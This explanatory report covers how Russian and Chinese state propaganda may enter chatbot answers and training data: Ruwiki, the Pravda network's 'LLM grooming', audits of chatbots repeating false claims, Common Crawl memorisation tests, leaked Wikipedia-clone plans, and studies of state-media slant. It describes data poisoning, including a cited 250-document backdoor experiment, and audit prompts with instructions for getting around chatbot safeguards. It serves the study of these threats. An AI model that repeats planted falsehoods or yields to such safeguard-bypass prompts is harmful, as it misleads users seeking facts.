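Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Head of Russia’s Human Rights Council condemns Yandex voice assistants* (2024) reports a complaint from Fadeyev, the official who had called for a national Wikipedia. He said Russia's two most common assistants, Alisa and Marusya, would not answer when asked who Donbas belongs to or what happened in Bucha. He noted with some surprise that ChatGPT answered and gave both sides. At least in 2024, Russian companies could stay out of trouble by having their assistants refuse such questions, which they could do with a filter added after training and without a rewritten encyclopedia. Fadeyev wanted the assistants to answer, and a developer who must supply the official version needs a text that contains it.

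Ruwiki is one such text, but there are others. According to RB.RU, a Russian business site, Putin has backed creating a Russian AI model for education, and one proposal is to train it on textbooks, curricula and vetted content. Ruwiki's history articles have moved closer to the state textbooks, so a model trained on those textbooks could give much the same account of the war even if Ruwiki were not in its training data. Sergei Leschina, who left the Russian Wikipedia team in 2015, predicted to The Economist that the authorities will soon compel local search engines and AI models to favor the rewritten history. The November warning to Wikimedia is consistent with his prediction.

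Foreign developers could also collect Ruwiki's pages by accident, since the site is public and operates under its own name. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes Wikipedia-style sites planned by Russia's Social Design Agency. Covert projects like these are harder to recognize than Ruwiki. The language filter for an English-only corpus like Olmo 3's would remove Ruwiki's pages. In a multilingual corpus, deduplication could sometimes keep Ruwiki's version of an article instead of Wikipedia's. Developers who know about Ruwiki can prevent this by blocking a single domain.

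The effect would differ greatly by subject. Russian-language news sites, blogs and archives contain so much about Bucha that one rewritten article would hardly change what a model learns. Far fewer texts mention a bay in the Dnipro delta or a small village near Donetsk, so a rewritten article about either could change more. Ruwiki's editors put at least 621 village articles into a category for the "Donetsk People's Republic". If Ruwiki noticeably influences models, it will probably do so in answers to routine geography questions that few users would think to check.

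A researcher could test whether a model had learned from Ruwiki by giving it the opening of an article that Ruwiki's editors had rewritten and seeing whether it continues with their wording or Wikipedia's. DFRLab used this kind of memorisation test on the RT article. The result would be better evidence than the model's answer to which country Zburevsky Kut is in, because the model could have learned Ruwiki's answer from Russian maps and official websites.

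## The Pravda network and the cloned wikis of the Social Design Agency

Ruwiki has a single domain and an openly Russian name, so a developer who knows about it can block it easily. The Pravda network is much harder to keep out because its operators run many websites that look like separate news outlets. *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) puts the number of active sites at nearly 300. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for Russian officials, has also planned copies of Wikipedia that hide their Russian origin. Chatbots sometimes cite Pravda sites, but there is little evidence so far that either project has changed what a model learned in training.

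### Millions of articles, few readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It concluded that TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea, administers the sites. The network is separate from the Communist Party's newspaper Pravda, whose name is Russian for "truth".

The sites take their names from Ukrainian cities, foreign countries, or subjects such as NATO and Trump, and they publish in dozens of languages, including Irish and Finnish. Almost all of their text comes from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, much of it in machine translation. *Noise Without Effect* (Marinier and Châtelet, 2026), a report for the Finnish company CheckFirst, examined how the network's French-language sites covered Armenia's coming election in the spring of 2026. It found eleven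 articles in a month that mentioned the vote or the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan. The articles openly listed their sources, which were the state news agency TASS, RT, Russian television channels and Telegram.

The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Marchl and colleagues counted 6.3 million in 2025, which together repeated 115 false claims. Very few people read the sites directly. In early 2025, one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT.

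The American Sunlight Project inferred from this mismatch that the operators were mainly trying to reach machines. It called the tactic LLM grooming: publishing large amounts of slanted text so that AI systems will learn it or retrieve it. Supporters of this view often quote John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who produces propaganda in Moscow. He told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan is known for his own fake local news sites, and TigerWeb does not seem to have explained its aims.

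The network's history also suggests that AI was not its original purpose. NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, dates the network's launch to April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (March 2025) treats an older Crimean news site as the first version and dates the network's pro-Kremlin content to 2014. The operators may have become interested in AI later. They may also be contractors paid by volume, who would have little reason to care who reads the articles.

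Text from the Pravda network could reach a chatbot's answers if the chatbot found it in a web search, if a trusted page such as a Wikipedia article repeated it, or if a developer included it in a training corpus.

### What chatbots find when they search

Most of the alarm about the network goes back to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), an audit of ten chatbots. The analysts chose 15 false claims that the network had spread and wrote three prompts for each: a neutral question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" request like one a propagandist might make, sometimes with instructions for getting around a chatbot's safeguards. Of the 450 answers, 151 (33.55%) repeated the claim, 217 refuted it and 82 did neither. When asked why Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned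 Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, six of the ten chatbots repeated the story as fact. Zelensky had not banned it, and the app had never been available in Ukraine.

NewsGuard went further than its audit supports when it wrote that the network's 3.6 million articles from 2024 "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems". Only 56 chatbot answers linked to the network, citing 92 different articles in total, and chatbots sometimes listed such articles even when refuting the false claim they were asked about. The other answers that repeated a false claim could have drawn on RT or a blog, since the network republishes material from other sources.

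Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. On April 22, 2025, they put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. Because chatbots often answer the same question differently, the researchers ran four sessions of each one in Manchester and four in Bern, which produced 416 answers. They recorded whether each answer supported the false claim and whether it cited a Pravda site.

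Only 21 answers (5%) supported the false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Just four used a Pravda link to support a falsehood. Among the other 30, about two-thirds warned that the claim was unverified or tied it to known disinformation, while a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives it more credit than it deserves. The type of question made a large difference to the citations:

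| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers citing a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three broad claims that the press has widely refuted | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| Five claims from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 |
| Five narrow claims that closely follow Pravda stories | Were NATO generals killed in Sumy by a Russian Iskander missile? | 160 | 20 |

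### Why the two audits disagree

Differences in the wording of the prompts probably explain much of the gap. Alyukov and colleagues used only neutral questions and asked for a yes or no, even for the five claims they took from NewsGuard. A chatbot is more likely to check the claim when asked "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" and to supply reasons when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, so outsiders cannot work out how many of the 151 bad answers came from leading or malign prompts.

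NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends these prompts on the grounds that real users often arrive with assumptions and that propagandists do use chatbots to write false stories. That is a good reason to test them, but not to average them with neutral questions, because malign prompts measure how readily a chatbot will help a propagandist, while the other prompts measure how often it misleads someone who wants to know the truth.

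The scoring also differed. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a note of caution, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They accuse NewsGuard of also counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation, but this is only partly fair, since under NewsGuard's rules an answer is a refutation if it identifies the claim as misinformation.

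NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the academics left out, including those of Mistral, Perplexity and Meta, and it ran its tests weeks earlier. NewsGuard points out that refutations appear online as a false claim gets older, so a later test will usually find better answers. Its own report on Truth Social was one such refutation. In an article for the University of Technology Sydney, Alena Radina reports that months later she tried two of NewsGuard's questions on ChatGPT and Copilot, and both called the stories false and linked to fact-checkers (UTS, 2025). She describes her test as anecdotal.

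The academic audit's results for individual chatbots are another reason to doubt that Pravda sites cause most of the errors. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot cited Pravda sites in more than a quarter of its answers and gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited one, but it was no more likely than ChatGPT to support the false claims. The network may still have caused some of the errors, because a chatbot can use a page without citing it.

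Copilot's results also conflict with a report by The Decoder, a technology news site, that Copilot had stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and begun citing the network's posts on the Russian social network VK. Microsoft may have blocked only some of the domains.

### Data voids

Alyukov and colleagues attribute their results to data voids, subjects on which a web search turns up little reliable information. Suppose a user asks whether the Pentagon supervises 13 laboratories developing biological weapons in Armenia. Newspapers have refuted the general story about American biological weapons many times, but few have written about 13 laboratories in Armenia. The search returns mostly pages that make the accusation, so the model must base its answer on them or on its training. On broader questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, good sources fill the results and displace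 the Pravda sites.

The researchers argue that if grooming worked, chatbots would cite Pravda in response to all kinds of questions. They found such citations almost only for narrow questions. They conclude that the gaps in reliable coverage matter more than the network's efforts, and that a user will rarely see its claims, because that requires a very specific question, a poorly covered subject, and a failure of the chatbot's safeguards.

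But a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story. Honest reporters haven't written about an event that never happened, so for the first few days every page about it is false. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) describes a case from January 2025, when Russian state media announced that a Danish F-16 instructor named Jepp Hansen had died in a missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. The Danish military said it had no such instructor. Chatbots from Meta and You.com repeated the story because nearly everything online about a pilot of that name came from the people who invented the story.

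Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone could target voids on purpose, but they argue that Pravda's operators translate pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately, whether or not the Western press has covered the subject, which doesn't look like careful targeting. This is a good argument about the operators' intentions, but a network that republishes everything will fill many voids without targeting them. The audit also provides little evidence about grooming through training data, because citations show what a chatbot found in a search.

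Voids are larger in languages with fewer news outlets. Sadeghi of NewsGuard reports that tests by The Times of London and a Nordic research group found chatbots especially likely to cite Pravda articles in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian. By contrast, when NewsGuard asked leading chatbots about the massacre in Bucha, which the world's press has covered extensively, only the Chinese model DeepSeek failed to identify it as a Russian atrocity.

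Later tests had widely varying results, largely because the testers chose questions of very different difficulty:

- In July 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard put 30 neutral and leading questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots refuted about three-quarters of them. They failed to challenge a claim less often than ordinary search engines did, though the AI summaries above search results failed more often.
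- Demos, a British think tank, analyzed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organization, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. About one in six supported or amplified the claims and 52% refuted them, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026).
- GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) covers a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Both models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers each.

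GDI, a group that monitors disinformation, chose subjects with known data voids, so its 70% figure is close to a worst case. It counted contested claims as well as false ones. Nobody has tested a random sample of the questions people ask, and Google told NPR that its test questions were "rare". Only the AI companies could supply a realistic rate, so Alyukov and colleagues want them to publish aggregate data on how people use chatbots.

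Individual failures show how retrieval goes wrong. In April 2026 NewsGuard asked Claude about a false claim that Human Rights Watch had reported 450 Ukrainians dying every month while crossing the Tisza river to escape the draft. Claude confirmed the figure, citing a Pravda site and an RT article from 2024. The RT article contradicted Claude's answer: it said that 45 men had died there, which was accurate at the time. Marchl and colleagues put ten pro-Kremlin falsehoods to Claude, each in a neutral and a leading prompt, and it repeated the falsehood in three of the 20 answers. That sample is too small to establish the decline in quality that they suggest.

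Blocking the network's sites only partly helps. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims, counting both false answers and non-answers. The equivalent rate in the March audit was 52%, though NewsGuard may have used harder claims then. Sadeghi writes that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains by May but were still repeating Russian falsehoods from other propaganda sites.

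### Pravda links on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors have also cited the network. DFRLab and CheckFirst searched every language edition in early 2025 and found 1,907 links to 162 of its sites, on 1,672 pages in 44 languages. The Russian edition had 922 links and the Ukrainian edition 580, together 79% of the total. The English edition had 133, and the small Bashkir and Tatar editions had 28 and 25.

DFRLab describes the pattern as strategic and coordinated, but it didn't identify the accounts that added the links. Much of its evidence fits an innocent explanation just as well. Most links led to the old Crimean site, which looks like an ordinary regional news outlet, and to sites about Ukrainian regions. Editors cited them mainly in biographies and chronologies of the war. On Ukrainian Wikipedia, articles with Pravda links covered Russian military losses and used plain words such as "invasion",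 so a Kremlin agent is unlikely to have written them. A volunteer looking for a source on a minor Crimean official or a Russian unit probably also faced a data void and used whatever turned up in the search results.

The public revision histories could settle the question. A handful of accounts adding hundreds of links in a short time would be good evidence of a campaign, while hundreds of established editors adding one or two each would suggest carelessness.

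We also can't infer much about an article's text from a link to a Pravda site. The sites republish a lot of routine news, so an editor may cite one for something true, such as a date. Others link to the sites to refute them. CheckFirst examined 153 Community Notes (corrections that users attach to posts on X) that referred to the network, and most cited it to expose a false story. The damage to Wikipedia depends on how many false statements cite these sites, and nobody seems to have counted them. If an editor did copy a false claim into an article, the claim could end up in Wikipedia dumps and training sets, even if the developer had blocked every Pravda domain.

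### Pravda pages in Common Crawl

Researchers have worried most about the training data route, because what a model learns this way is hard to undo. DFRLab's April 2026 audit of Common Crawl found 37 articles from the main English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The number of pages has grown dramatically but is still small. Even if all 40,000 had arrived in the same month, they would have made up one in 50,000 items in that month's release, and filters like those used for Olmo 3 discard most of each release.

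Deduplication works especially well against mass copying, as in Marinier and Châtelet's study of another Russian operation, Storm-1516. They downloaded 37,370 articles from 56 fake news sites aimed at Armenia and found that 35,470 of them (94.9%) were duplicates. One article on the Armenian clergy appeared 837 times. Some pages still contained stray replies from the language model that the operators had used for rewriting, including 109 copies of an error message that the text could not be rewritten because it was not a news article. A good filter would reduce this collection to about 2,000 texts. It would remove less of the Pravda network's output, because the network publishes the same story in many languages, and translated or thoroughly reworded copies are harder to catch.

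DFRLab could not test whether any model had memorised Pravda articles, because the model it used, Llama 3.1 405B Base, was trained on text up to December 2023, before the network published most of its articles. It could test the older RT story about American biological laboratories, which the model continued nearly word for word. DFRLab suggests that such stories can have an outsized effect because few non-Russian outlets have written about the subject, which is the data void argument applied to training.

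The researchers had less success with two other operations. Common Crawl archived nearly 10,000 pages during 2023 from Reliable Russian News, a site belonging to the long-running Russian campaign Doppelgänger, but the researchers could not get the model to reproduce any of the site's articles. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media under other names, had many sites in the archive, but the copies that DFRLab checked contained no article text. Glassbridge sites also carried a press release about a documentary by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, and the model reproduced the release almost verbatim. DFRLab credits this to Glassbridge, but the model could have learned the text from the commercial service PR Newswire, which also distributed it.

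DFRLab takes the Doppelgänger result as a sign that archived pages don't always reach a model, but the failed test doesn't prove that Meta filtered the site out. Models can recite only a small part of their training data, mostly text that they saw many times. Ten thousand pages that each appeared once or twice could have influenced how the model describes the war, even if it can't repeat any of them. For the same reason, the RT result is weak evidence about the thousands of articles that Common Crawl archived less often.

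The researchers therefore have weak support for their claim that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on Russian foreign policy. They cite an experiment in which 250 planted documents were enough to compromise a model, but those documents taught it only to react to a trigger phrase, which is much easier than changing its account of a war that thousands of newspapers have covered. As with Ruwiki, the risk is more plausible for obscure subjects and small languages. It is also greater for small developers, who DFRLab notes rely more on public archives and filter them less.

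### The Social Design Agency's leaked plans

Doppelgänger was largely the work of the Social Design Agency, which Ilya Gambashidze founded in 2002. The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the agency. In 2024 the US Justice Department said the agency had impersonated media outlets and government bodies in a campaign directed by the Russian government.

In May 2026 unknown hackers announced that they had broken into the agency's network and published many of its documents, according to Media.am's *Leaked SDA Files Show Hybrid Operations Against Armenia* (2026). The 73 files that Baker and Bengani reviewed for Bloomberg date from May 2023 to April 2026. They include proposals, chats and screenshots, and mention a Kremlin official, Sofia Zakharova, who discussed funding and approvals with the agency's staff.

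The Armenian site warned that someone could have slipped forgeries in among real documents, though it thought most were genuine. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg the same, based on the content and on similarities to the agency's papers that came out in 2024. Baker and Bengani checked what they could. Historical records of internet addresses confirmed that 42 websites visible in the agency's screenshots had existed, nearly all on one Russian server address that also appears in the files, a match that would have been hard to fake.

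One file, "Projects 2026", dated January 15, lists the agency's eight projects for the year. An English translation appears in *Projects 2026*, a blog post on the website of the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky. Two of the projects are "self-populating knowledge bases", one for Germany and one for Armenia, copies of Wikipedia meant to rank above the original in search results. The staff reported that they had set up servers and were still assembling the text. The German database already held over 200,000 pages and the Armenian one over 50,000.

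The monthly targets were the same for both countries. Staff would edit 100 articles, make 100 images, promote edited articles in search engines 200 times, and "train" six AI platforms on the edited articles 500 times. The file does not explain the last item. Outsiders can't adjust the weights of a commercial model, so the staff probably meant showing the articles to chatbots. This would not normally change the answers other users get.

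Some reports made the plan sound larger than it was. Media.am wrote that the Armenian clone contained more than 50,000 edited pages, and JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* refers to a goal of more than 50,000 clone websites. The file describes a database of 50,000 pages. At 100 edits a month, the staff would have changed 1,200 pages in a year, or 2.4%. The share in Germany would have been 0.6%. Ruwiki's editors, who worked openly and had more money, changed 1.75% of their pages in the first months. Most of the text in each case would stay accurate, which would make the altered pages more convincing.

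In a separate proposal for Armenia, dated April 14, the agency planned for editors to track which articles attracted the most readers and insert links and blocks of text there, including invented crimes attributed to a leading politician. According to Media.am, the examples included the pages on Yerevan and the judicial system. The agency also placed the servers in Turkey so that anyone who discovered the project would suspect the Turks. It promised 5,000 visitors a day within three months.

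### What Bloomberg confirmed

Baker and Bengani found three websites, registered in January 2026, that contained Russian-language Wikipedia articles about Armenia. On one of them, the article on the Armenian diaspora matched Russian Wikipedia's except that someone had removed references to the dissolution of the Soviet Union. This is the only alteration they describe, and it is much milder than the invented crimes in the April proposal. The hosting company suspended the sites on June 9, two days after Pashinyan won the election.

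Several pieces of evidence link these sites to the agency. The sites were registered in the same month that the agency's staff reported progress on an Armenian clone. News websites run by SNG-Media, which a leaked brochure lists as a partner of the agency, credited images to one of the three sites, although the same images were available from Wikipedia or stock libraries. Marinier and Châtelet found in company records that SNG-Media became a shareholder in an organization called Caspian 2030, alongside the agency and Gambashidze. The British government sanctioned Caspian 2030 in May 2026 as "a new SDA vehicle". Together, these findings are fairly strong evidence that the agency built at least a small version of the Armenian project.

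The agency's own papers are the only source for the rest of the plan. No one outside the agency has reported how many people visited the Armenian sites or found a chatbot that cited them. The agency had good reason to exaggerate, because its staff reported to the officials who approved its funding. Alyukov and colleagues note that Russian propagandists often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. Dougan has boasted of infecting about 35% of the world's AI. That figure is suspiciously close to the share of false answers in NewsGuard's audits, which did not measure how much of the world's AI was infected.

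The German project is even harder to check. The planning file does not name the websites, and Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, told Bloomberg only that it knew about the leak. The 200,000 pages may never have left the Social Design Agency's database. If they did go online, AI developers have no published list of domains to block.

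## Chinese state media and state rules in AI training data

The Pravda network and the Social Design Agency publish their text on purpose-built websites, which developers can exclude from a corpus once they have identified them. The Chinese government's influence on training data is much harder to filter out. The government tells newspapers what to print, thousands of ordinary websites repeat the wording, and crawlers collect it with other text. Since November 2025, a national standard has also specified what Chinese AI companies should keep out of their training data.

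### Planting text and controlling the press

The officials who script Chinese newspaper articles want to persuade human readers, whereas the operators of the Pravda sites may be writing for machines. Any effect of the Chinese articles on language models is a by-product that would occur even if no official had ever thought about AI.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, May 2026) examined this by-product in six studies. Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts, who worked on the paper, had also run the earlier experiment on Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia. The paper compares the mechanism to data poisoning, though it can happen without anyone intending it.

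When a government controls the press, coordinated articles add copies of its wording to a training corpus, and censorship removes text that would have contradicted it. Funding adds to the imbalance because state outlets don't depend on subscriptions and so often leave their articles free to read and crawl, while newspapers such as the New York Times are suing to stop AI companies from using their work without payment.

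For examples of state-coordinated media, meaning news text that a government scripts or selects, the researchers used 530,694 newspaper articles from 2012 to 2022. Several of them had already traced these articles, which appeared in both Party and commercial newspapers, to scripts from the central government. The researchers added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. Alibaba developed the app, reportedly in coordination with the Communist Party's Publicity Department.

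### Scripted wording in an open corpus

AI companies rarely publish their training data, so the first study used CulturaX, an open multilingual dataset built from cleaned releases of Common Crawl. The researchers searched its roughly 189 million Chinese documents for ones that shared many five-word sequences with the state-coordinated articles. They measured the overlap with cosine similarity, this time applied to counts of word sequences instead of word embeddings, and treated any pair at or above 0.2 as a match. For example, two documents that each contain 400 different sequences once and share 80 of them have a similarity of 80 / (√400 × √400) = 0.2. To check this cutoff, two assistants read a sample of pairs. Among those between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant thought that 85.6% involved copying, from each other or from a shared source, and the other thought that 94.8% did.

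Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese part. The share was higher in documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten web addresses with the most matches included a Beijing party site and the state news agency Xinhua, but also a biotechnology company, a site for reading novels and a machine manufacturer, each with more than 1,500 matches. The list of known addresses is incomplete, so the true share from official sites is probably higher, but a developer who blocked every listed address would still keep most of the matching documents.

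Most matches were not reprints of whole articles. Many were pages that combined several pieces of content, only some of which overlapped with state media. Waight and colleagues think official phrases spreading across the Chinese internet explain more of the matches than required reprints do. The 3.1 million documents therefore contain some official wording, but they are not all propaganda articles. However, the two collections cover only a fraction of what the state controls. The researchers found higher match rates when they repeated the search with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and almost 90,000 transcripts of the main evening news.

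### What the "41 times" comparison measures

The best-known number from this study is that Chinese state-coordinated media is about 41 times as common in the corpus as Chinese Wikipedia. The study's companion website describes the match rate as 41 times "that of Chinese Wikipedia". The comparison in the paper is less direct. It sets documents that contain matching text, wherever they appeared, against documents whose web address belongs to Wikipedia, so the second count leaves out every site that copies Wikipedia.

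They reported two other comparisons, one using addresses on both sides and one using text on both sides:

| State side | Wikipedia side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with text matching state-coordinated media: 1.64% | Documents at a Wikipedia address: 0.0402% | about 41 |
| Documents at a government or court address: 1.65% | Documents at a Wikipedia address: 0.0402% | about 41 |
| Documents with text matching state-coordinated media: 1.64% | Documents with text matching a Wikipedia article: 0.13% | about 12 |

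The third row is the fairest comparison of how widely the two kinds of text have spread, because the same test was applied to two collections of similar size. The result is still striking, but less than a third of the better-known number.

None of these ratios describes a finished training set. A company that included the Chinese Wikipedia dump several times, as the makers of Soofi S did with the English one, could bring the ratio well below 12.

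### What commercial models can recite

The second study looked for the same wording in commercial models, whose training data the researchers could not inspect. They statistically selected the 1,000 twenty-word phrases most distinctive of state-coordinated media and the 1,000 most distinctive of other Chinese web text. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked for the rest, with the model set to choose its most likely continuation.

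The researchers counted a continuation as memorised if its normalized edit distance from the real ending was below 0.4. This distance is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text, so identical texts score 0. By this test, two Claude 3 models and three GPT models from OpenAI completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state-coordinated phrases. The rates for ordinary web phrases were no higher. With a stricter limit of 0.2, the models completed about half as many state phrases.

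These percentages don't measure how much state media the models have memorised overall, because the researchers chose phrases that were common and distinctive. One phrase includes the party slogans "Four Consciousnesses" and "Two Upholds", which Chinese officials often repeat.

An obvious objection is that a stock phrase may have only one natural ending, which a model could guess without having seen it in state media. To test this, the researchers looked up how each phrase continued in about 9.5 million CulturaX documents and calculated its entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

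H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which the phrase had ending i, so H is 0 if the phrase always ends the same way. That was true of 44% of the ordinary web phrases, many of which are disclaimers that Chinese websites copy from one another, but only about 6% of the state phrases. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, but the models completed them at least as often.

The researchers also tested longer passages, chosen at random from articles that many newspapers had printed. The models reproduced some of these nearly word for word, including a report that lists the officials on stage at an opening session. This is good evidence that the training data included complete articles, but it can't show which website they came from.

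### Extra training on scripted news

The third study is the only one that changed what a model learned. It used Llama 2 13B, an open model that Meta had trained on very little Chinese text, so it had probably seen almost no Chinese state media. The researchers continued its pretraining on three separate collections:

- scripted news articles
- other articles from the same state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
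- Chinese web pages from CulturaX that had little overlap with state-coordinated media, matched by length

They saved a copy of the model after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000. Each example was a passage of at most 512 tokens, so the first copy had learned from at most 3.3 million tokens of new text. They then trained each copy to answer questions, using the same set of mostly English examples.

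Each copy of the model answered 144 questions about China in Chinese. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from a version without the extra pretraining and judged which was more favorable to the Chinese government. After extra pretraining on 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model gave the more favorable answer in almost 80% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if the extra text had no effect.

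All three collections made the answers more favorable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. The original model and the one trained on ordinary Chinese web pages both answered yes to the question "Is China an autocracy?" The models trained on scripted news and on other state-controlled articles both answered no, but the first described the socialist system as a form of democracy, while the second described the political system as a hybrid. These last two models learned from the same press on similar subjects, so something about the scripted text itself, perhaps its repetition of fixed phrases, made a difference.

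The effect also spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese, then Japanese, then Korean, and it was weak in English. Traditional Chinese, Japanese and Korean share progressively fewer tokens with the simplified Chinese of the articles.

The experiment shows that scripted news can cause a model to praise the Chinese government. It does not show how much scripted news affects a commercial model, mainly because the researchers trained the model on the scripted articles last, and recent text influences a model more than earlier text does. They raise this problem in the paper and in their article for Good Authority, a political science website. The extra training also used only scripted articles, whereas an ordinary corpus would mix them with millions of other documents.

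The effect also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer Meta model. It weakened when the researchers translated the question-answering examples into Chinese, which suggests that developers could offset part of the slant by doing more of the later training in the affected language.

### The same question in Chinese and English

If the Chinese press partly shapes a model's answers about China, those answers should be more favorable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. The researchers published their plan in advance, asked the model the same political questions in both languages, and translated the answers so that each pair could be compared in a single language. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese, who were not told the original language of each answer, chose the one that reflected more positively on the person, institution or country.

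Raters chose the answer to the Chinese-language question 75.3% of the time on 70 questions about China, and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on 191 questions about other countries and their leaders. Within the second group, however, they leaned clearly toward the Chinese-language answer on some questions and toward the English-language answer on others.

A larger test of 828 questions about six countries, scored by an AI judge, suggests a likely reason. Answers in Chinese were usually more favorable to the governments of Russia and North Korea as well, which are both on good terms with Beijing, in 53.5% to 77.8% of comparisons depending on the model. On China, the share ranged from 68.8% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. It was also higher for OpenAI's larger model, GPT-4o (84.0%), than for GPT-3.5 (72.6%). The researchers checked the AI judge against human labels, and correcting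 for its errors hardly changed the results.

The percentages count how often one answer was warmer than the other, not how much warmer it was. A model could therefore score 80% even if the differences in tone were small or all of its answers were fairly critical.

Because questions invented by researchers may differ from what people ask, the fifth study used 822 real Chinese-language prompts to ChatGPT that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, along with 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The prompts came from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users let researchers keep in return for free access to a chatbot. All four models again gave more favorable answers in Chinese.

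Only an estimated 1.7% of WildChat's Chinese-language conversations began with a prompt about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, users asked the chatbot to write something in 46, often a school essay or a document for work, and asked for information or an opinion in 29. A student who hands in an essay on the party's achievements may welcome the official wording, and that essay can be posted online and end up in later training data.

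### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. It covered 37 countries, such as Denmark, Vietnam and Turkmenistan, that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. One government can therefore influence most of the press in that language. Spanish and Arabic would not suit this test because many governments influence what people publish in them.

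Four models answered about 134 questions on each country, in the country's language and in English. An AI judge again chose the answer more favorable to the government, and the researchers compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index from Reporters Without Borders. The less free a country's press, the more often the judge chose the local-language answer. In the countries with the freest press, the answers in the two languages hardly differed, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

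The pattern persisted when the researchers used other measures of press freedom, and nearly always when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language. It mostly vanished when they asked about the United States or China instead of the home country. So in Turkmen or Vietnamese, for example, the models were more favorable to the government that controls the press in that language, not just more polite in general.

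This is still a correlation across 37 countries. Countries where the government controls the press also differ from others in wealth, education and how much their citizens publish online, and the study cannot separate the effect of press control from all of these differences.

### What else could explain the gap

The fourth study was also an experiment, but it varied the language of the question. It showed that asking in Chinese makes a model's answers more favorable, though it did not explain why.

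Patriotism is one possible cause, since people who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English, whether or not anyone censors them. The Danish and Finnish results count against this as a complete explanation, because Danes write most of the Danish web and the models' answers about Denmark were no more favorable in Danish. Patriotism also can't easily explain why answers in Chinese favored North Korea.

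Another possibility is that a model infers from the language that the person asking probably lives in China, and adjusts its tone to suit them. None of the six studies tests this directly. This adjustment could also explain the result for North Korea, if the model predicts that a Chinese reader will be friendlier to China's allies.

The training developers do after pretraining may also matter. If a company does most of its work on balance and accuracy in English, a slant learned in pretraining would survive better in other languages. The Llama 2 experiment fits this idea, since the effect was weaker after Chinese question-answering training. If so, the developer would be partly responsible for the gap between languages, though the slant itself would still come from pretraining.

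Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone, but argue that state control of the media best explains the results of all six. Their argument is persuasive that the state has some influence, but how much of the gap it causes is unknown. Even the ordinary web pages made Llama 2 more favorable to China, so some gap would probably exist without any scripted news, although those pages also come from a censored internet. To measure the state's share, a developer would have to train two large models identical except for the state-coordinated text, which would be very expensive.

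State influence is not always harmful. In a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, the researchers found signs that public health agencies affect models in much the same way. They expect the influence to be strongest when an institution publishes a great deal, repeats its wording, and uses a language that few other countries share and that has little text online. A health ministry with a consistent message can also meet these conditions.

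### Results from newer models

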